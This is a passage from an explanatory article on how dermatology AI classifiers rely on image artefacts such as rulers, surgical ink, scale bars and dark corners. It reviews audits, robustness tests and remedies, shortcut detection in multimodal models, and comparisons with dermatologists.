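These networks had still learned a good deal about lesions. The same Inception-v4 networks reached 78.5% on the Atlas, compared with 83.5% for those trained on the ordinary ISIC images. On the trap test, what they had learned about artefacts seems to have roughly cancelled out what they had learned about lesions.

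Sorting images by artefact may also have made the test harder in other ways. Melanomas without rulers and moles with rulers might come disproportionately from certain clinics, or be unusual cases. Giving every image the same background raised Inception-v4's score only to 55.8%. Bissoto and colleagues attribute the small gain to artefacts that lie on top of the lesion, but unusual lesions would have the same effect. ResNet18 improved much more, to 62.4%, so the background did mislead that network.

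The trap sets show that networks will readily use artefacts that are strongly linked to the diagnosis, but the hand-made labels suggest that these links are several times weaker in ordinary collections.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to remove the bias with a method called Learning Not to Learn. The network's early layers feed one classifier for the diagnosis and seven for the artefacts, and training adjusts those layers to make the diagnosis easier to predict from them and the artefacts harder. With ResNet18, this raised the score on the trap test from 44.7% to 51.4%, which is still about chance, and on the Atlas's dermoscopic images from 72.2% to 76.0%. On the Atlas's ordinary close-up photographs, the score rose from 65.8% to 68.2%, a gain about as large as the spread between runs. In *Artifact-based domain generalization of skin lesion models* (2022), Bissoto, Barata and colleagues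 grouped the training images by artefact and diagnosis and trained the network to do well on its worst group. They reported an improvement of 15 points in heavily biased settings, but warned that removing the influence of known artefacts may not help on images from elsewhere.

### Measuring how much a classifier uses an artefact

Detecting a ruler in an image doesn't show that a diagnostic network uses it, and recent audits have tried to measure use directly. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) removed the 795 images with a round microscope-lens artefact from the 2019 ISIC contest images. They then pasted an artificial version of the artefact into a chosen share of the melanoma images, from none to 90%, and trained a network on each set. Their method estimates how much of the variation in a network's internal signals each artefact explains, after accounting for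 the diagnosis and the other artefacts.

As the researchers added the lens to more melanoma images, its share of the variation in the network's output that was explained by the listed artefacts and diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43%. In a network trained without the lens, the share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when nearly all the melanomas in the audit images had one. A standard method, which only checks whether an artefact is detectable in the network's signals, falsely attributed up to 12% to the lens in the same situation. Such false positives are why the detection scores in the 2020 follow-up can't establish what the diagnostic networks were using.

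The lens added only 0.2 points to the network's accuracy when it was in 10% of the melanoma images, even though its correlation with melanoma was already 0.30. At 90% it added 7.0 points. The natural correlation between rulers and melanoma in these images was weaker, at 0.18, which suggests that a typical artefact would add little to the accuracy of a network given the whole lesion. But the accuracy figure is an average over all the diagnoses in the contest, so it understates the effect of a change that affects mainly melanoma.

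The ruler figure also depends on who did the labelling. Rane and colleagues labelled 260 images as having a ruler, with a separate category for one style of ruler, while Wegley and colleagues counted 3,445 images with ruler marks in the same collection. If a set of labels misses many rulers, any correlation calculated from it could be far from the true value.

Colour is a possible cue that none of the seven labels covers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to change one property of a skin image at a time and recorded how melanoma classifiers responded. Stronger pigmentation raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers trained on images from the 2020 ISIC contest, as a dermatologist might hope. But changing only the picture's overall colour also shifted the scores. The average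 shift ranged from 0.84 to 2.49 on a logarithmic scale, depending on the classifier, which is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds of melanoma by about 2 to 12.

Overall colour depends partly on the camera and lighting, so it could carry the kind of trace that Bissoto and colleagues had in mind. But it also depends on the patient's skin and the lesion. The generator changed the colour of the whole picture, at a resolution of only 128 by 128 pixels. An earlier audit of five dermatology classifiers by DeGrave and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that they used the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the image as well as the lesion's pigmentation. Skin texture could reflect the patient's age or the camera's focus, and knowing that a classifier uses texture doesn't reveal which.

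## Whether artefacts mislead classifiers that can see the lesion

The claim that a ruler can lead a classifier to label a lesion as cancer predates the 2019 experiment and comes from Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist and one of Esteva's co-authors. In Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, he explained that the team's algorithm was "more likely to call it cancer" when a picture contained a ruler, because lesions photographed with rulers in their dataset were more often malignant. He told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them.

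Novoa gave no figures in either interview. He didn't say whether the team had added rulers to pictures and watched the scores change, or had inferred the effect from the correlation. His account is hard to reconcile with the team's published conclusion, based on nine saliency maps, that the network ignored the background.

The story probably entered the research literature through a short article by members of the same team, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The article discusses two letters about the promise and pitfalls of the technique. Its abstract doesn't mention rulers, so Novoa's interviews are the firmer evidence.

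### Changing only the artefact

A better test is to show a trained classifier the same lesion with and without the artefact. Researchers have done this with ink, scale bars and dark corners, each time using a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe.

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports tests of a classifier on 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, with and without ink. The classifier raised false alarms on 17 nevi without ink and 58 with it. It missed one melanoma without ink and none with it. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures down to the lesion, the number of false alarms fell to three. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), which reuses these images, some of the marks were real ink on skin and others were added digitally.

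Many dermoscopes print a small scale bar on the picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to pictures of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Two of the scale bars had no significant effect on specificity, but the other four reduced it from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%.

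*Dark corners.* In another test of Moleanalyzer-Pro, researchers added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 173 benign and 60 malignant lesions. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large ones raised false alarms from 6 to 21 and lowered missed cancers from 6 to 2, although the drop in missed cancers could be due to chance.

| Images | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | AUC (%) |
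|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7 | 84.1 | 96.9 |
| Ink | 100 | 45.8 | 92.2 |
| Ink removed by cropping | 100 | 97.2 | 99.3 |
| No scale bar | 87.0 | 87.9 | 95.3 |
| Scale bars, six designs | 87.0–95.7 | 0–43.9 with four designs | 52.0–84.8 with two designs |
| No dark corners | 90.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Large dark corners | 96.7 | 87.9 | 96.2 |

These tests show that an artefact can change a classifier's output while the lesion is in full view, which the boxed images could not show. They don't reveal what Bissoto's networks were using, because the commercial classifiers were trained on different images. The ink paper suggests that ink was more common on melanomas than on moles in its classifier's training images. In Bissoto's images, ink was slightly more common on benign lesions, so a network trained on them would have been unlikely to learn ink as a sign of malignancy.

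A learned correlation may not be the whole explanation. A classifier's output can also change unpredictably when an image contains something rare in its training images, so an unfamiliar scale bar might affect the output even if scale bars in those images had no link to cancer.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

Specificity can fall sharply while a classifier still ranks lesions as well as before. If an artefact moved every score in the earlier nine-lesion example halfway towards 1, the lowest score would rise from 0.05 to 0.525. All nine lesions would then be above the threshold of 0.5, and specificity would drop from 80% to zero. But the lesions would stay in the same order, so the AUC would still be 85%, and raising the threshold to 0.75 would restore the original results.

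Large dark corners had an effect of this kind, since the AUC barely moved. Ink mostly did too, though it also lowered the AUC by almost five points. The effects of the scale bars varied more. At least two of the four designs that ruined specificity had no significant effect on the AUC, but one design reduced the AUC to 52%, barely better than guessing. With the design that reduced specificity to zero, the classifier flagged every nevus and still missed at least one melanoma, which no change of threshold could repair.

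Even a pure shift is hard to correct in a clinic, where only some pictures contain the artefact. If only the benign lesions that scored 0.4 and 0.1 in the example had ink on them, their scores would rise to 0.7 and 0.55. They would then rank above malignant lesions they used to rank below, and the AUC would fall from 85% to 75%. A threshold high enough to classify the inked moles as benign would miss more of the cancers without ink. The AUCs in the table understate this problem because they come from sets in which either every picture had the artefact or none did. But if doctors put ink mainly on melanomas, the same rise in scores would increase the AUC.

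Most of the errors in these tests were false alarms, which lead to unnecessary biopsies. A missed melanoma is far more dangerous, but two of the tests had only 23 melanomas each, too few to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity. An artefact linked to benign lesions can also make a classifier miss a cancer. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Nauta and colleagues trained a network on pictures where coloured patches appeared only beside benign lesions. When they inserted patches into pictures of malignant lesions, the network misdiagnosed significantly more of them.

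At least some classifiers do use the lesion. Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, used ISIC images to test whether the output of two leading classifiers depended on particular features in ways that the true diagnosis could not explain. Both classifiers used asymmetry, border and dermoscopic structures, but not colour. They also used the patient's age, skin colour and the presence of coloured patches. A network cannot read age directly off a picture, so the test may have picked up wrinkles, sun damage or some other trace of it.

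### Cropping, cleaner pictures and retraining

These faults are at least partly fixable. In the ink test, the classifier did better on the cropped pictures than on pictures of the same lesions before anyone had marked them, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It also removes everything else around the lesion and makes the lesion larger in the frame, and either change could have helped.

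Cropping away black corners doesn't help every network. German researchers trained networks on two public collections and tested them on pictures from a Portuguese hospital, most of which had black corners. For networks trained on one collection, cropping raised specificity from 30.9% to 65.8% and lowered sensitivity by only two points. For networks trained on images from the 2017 ISIC contest, cropping raised specificity by four points but lowered sensitivity from 82.0% to 67.5%.

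The same researchers also tried the reverse of Bissoto's experiment, training networks on images with the skin around the lesion removed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Removing the background lowered the score by two or three points on new images from the training collection. On images from two other collections, it raised the score from 57.6% to 69.9% and from 77.6% to 78.2%.

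We would expect this pattern if the background held clues that worked only on pictures from the same source as the training data, but almost all of the improvement came from the Portuguese pictures. On pictures from two German hospitals, the networks did about five points worse without the background, possibly because the software had outlined the lesions badly. The result does show that networks can reach similar scores without the surrounding skin, so a high score on full images needn't depend on it.

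Another remedy is to keep artefacts out of the pictures. The ink researchers advise against skin markings in images meant for a classifier, and Winkler and colleagues advise against scale bars unless the manufacturer has taken specific measures against their effects. This is easy to do, but it relies on every clinic following the rule, and it doesn't remove artefacts from the older pictures that researchers use for training.

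The alternative is to train the classifier to ignore the artefact. Pewton and colleagues collected 6,126 pictures without dark corners and 4,124 with them; half of each group were melanomas. They trained one network on the clean pictures, one on the same pictures with hard-edged black corners added, and one with blurred, more realistic corners. Because they added corners to melanomas and other lesions alike, the corners could not help a network predict the diagnosis. The networks trained with artificial corners did better on pictures with real ones, mainly by correctly identifying more of the benign lesions.

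The correlation between an artefact and the diagnosis can also depend heavily on how researchers assemble a collection. In that paper, Pewton and colleagues started from a set of ISIC images with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. Dark corners appeared in 2,062 of the melanoma pictures and 569 of the others, or about 42% and 12%, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.34. The correlation was 0.08 in the smaller ISIC sample that Bissoto and colleagues labelled. Dark corners would therefore have been a much better predictor of melanoma for a network trained on the larger set.

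However, developers can retrain a classifier with artificial corners only because they know that corners are a problem. The same method can't protect it from a camera trace that nobody has identified.

### A certified classifier and repeat photographs

Two pictures of the same lesion are never identical, even without an obvious artefact. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions at Heidelberg's university hospital. They varied the zoom, rotated the camera in quarter turns, or just took the picture again, then ran Moleanalyzer-Pro on all the images.

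On the first picture of each lesion, the classifier had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. Across the repeat pictures, its score changed by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its classification switched between benign and malignant 7.5% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues call this high robustness, but they recommend the product as a support for doctors' decisions, not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool.

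Both judgements are reasonable. Rotating the camera, changing the zoom or retaking the picture did much less damage than ink or the worst scale bars. But one change of verdict in 13 matters to the patient. The conditions were also favourable, because a single hospital used one standardized imaging system from the classifier's manufacturer. The study can't show how steady the verdicts would be across different cameras and clinics.

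Moleanalyzer-Pro is certified in class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. Certification lets the manufacturer sell the product for its stated purpose, but it does not mean that the product has been found to diagnose as well as a dermatologist. The classifier in the ink test already had European approval when the researchers found the fault.

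Approval doesn't guarantee lasting use, either. The US Food and Drug Administration approved its first AI device for dermatology, MelaFind, in 2011. MelaFind used visible and near-infrared light to help dermatologists decide which lesions to biopsy, but its maker has since discontinued it.

### Shortcuts in general multimodal models

Multimodal models take text and images as input and respond in text. They can classify skin lesions without task-specific training, but outsiders seldom know which images the models were trained on, which makes spurious correlations harder to trace.

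In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o classified lesions about equally well on light and dark skin when the prompt contained no worked examples. When they added examples, it improved on dark skin and got worse on light skin. A small open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, behaved similarly, so the researchers used it to look for the cause.

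Their method tests thousands of words at once, including the 20,000 most common in English. A separate network rates how well each word fits each picture. The researchers use these ratings to find a direction in the model's internal signals that corresponds to each word, then calculate whether a small push in that direction makes the answer "malignant" more likely. They treat words with a consistent effect as possible influences on the model and check them by editing the pictures.

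To validate their method, they trained models on artificial pictures with a known spurious cue, then reversed the cue's link to the label in the pictures used for the audit. Their method correctly identified the direction of the cue's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that uses only correlations between pictures and answers. Their method failed with cues that depend on position in the picture, which is a drawback for skin images because a lesion's size and position in the frame can be cues.

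Janizek and colleagues edited pictures of skin lesions and confirmed that the models depended on features the method had flagged. General models can therefore rely on shortcuts too. But the method needs access to a model's internal signals, which companies don't usually provide, so the results don't show which features GPT-4o or any newer commercial model uses.

### Comparisons with dermatologists under more realistic conditions

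The reader studies of 2017 and 2018 mostly required a choice between two diagnoses. Luc Thomas, a French dermatologist, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that such contests are unfair to doctors. He and his co-authors, led by Anriot, used a test that also includes other skin cancers, harmless growths that resemble cancer, and rare tumours, and published the results in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026.

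The test drew on 1,117 standardized cases, and 652 physicians took it a total of 1,092 times between 2023 and 2025, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience gave the correct diagnosis 74.2% of the time. PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data before being adapted to a task), scored 72.2% from the image alone. A multimodal model scored 66.3%, and an older network of the kind used in the early reader studies scored 56.7%.

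PanDerm beat doctors with less than three years' experience and matched those with three to ten. It scored two points below the most experienced group, a small gap compared with the differences among those experts. The older network's poor result is more damaging to the original claim, which was based on networks of that type.

*Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that AI did better than the doctors when lesions only had to be classified as benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 82%, and it correctly identified 94% to 97% of benign lesions as benign. If those figures describe the same model, its sensitivity was only about 67% to 70%, so it missed nearly a third of the malignant lesions. The doctors accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers. Balanced accuracy gives missed cancers and false alarms equal weight,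 but a dermatologist deciding whether to remove a possible melanoma would not.

These were test cases, not patients in a consulting room, despite the "real-world" headlines. A study on patients has to record each diagnosis before anyone knows whether it is right. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* shows one way to do this. Two Korean hospitals recruited patients with suspected skin cancer in 2020, and the researchers excluded cases in which a referral note gave away the biopsy result or doctors recorded their first impressions more than 24 hours after the visit. Of the 285 cases in the final analysis, 270 had a pathologist's diagnosis. The study compared trainees who had an algorithm's help with trainees who didn't, which is closer to how clinics would use a classifier than a contest between doctors and the classifier.

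The ISIC Archive includes images from another prospective study, which tested the melanoma algorithm ADAE. All the patients had agreed to a biopsy to rule out melanoma. The biopsies make the diagnoses reliable, but the study leaves out every lesion that doctors considered harmless, so its results can't show how many false alarms the algorithm would raise among ordinary moles.

Results from clinics are mixed. *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting* reports sensitivities of 95.4% and 96.4% for two algorithms, with specificities of 90.3% and 94.9%. These figures are strong, but including skin conditions that are not growths raised the specificities. The algorithms were less reliable at naming a malignant lesion than at flagging it, with 72% and 76% accuracy. Most of the naming mistakes confused one malignant diagnosis with another, which would still send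 the patient to a doctor.

Classifiers did much worse on nail disorders. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, a prospective study of 20 cases, AI algorithms correctly classified 13.9% of tumours, compared with 74.5% for dermatologists. Only two cases were malignant, and nails look quite unlike the moles in most training collections, so the study provides little evidence about melanoma on skin. It does show how far performance can fall on images unlike those used in training.

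None of these studies measured whether patients were better off. Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist and one of Janizek's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that the field had some very early prospective trials but no large randomized ones showing that AI devices improve outcomes, or that they catch skin cancer as well as dermatologists while requiring fewer biopsies.
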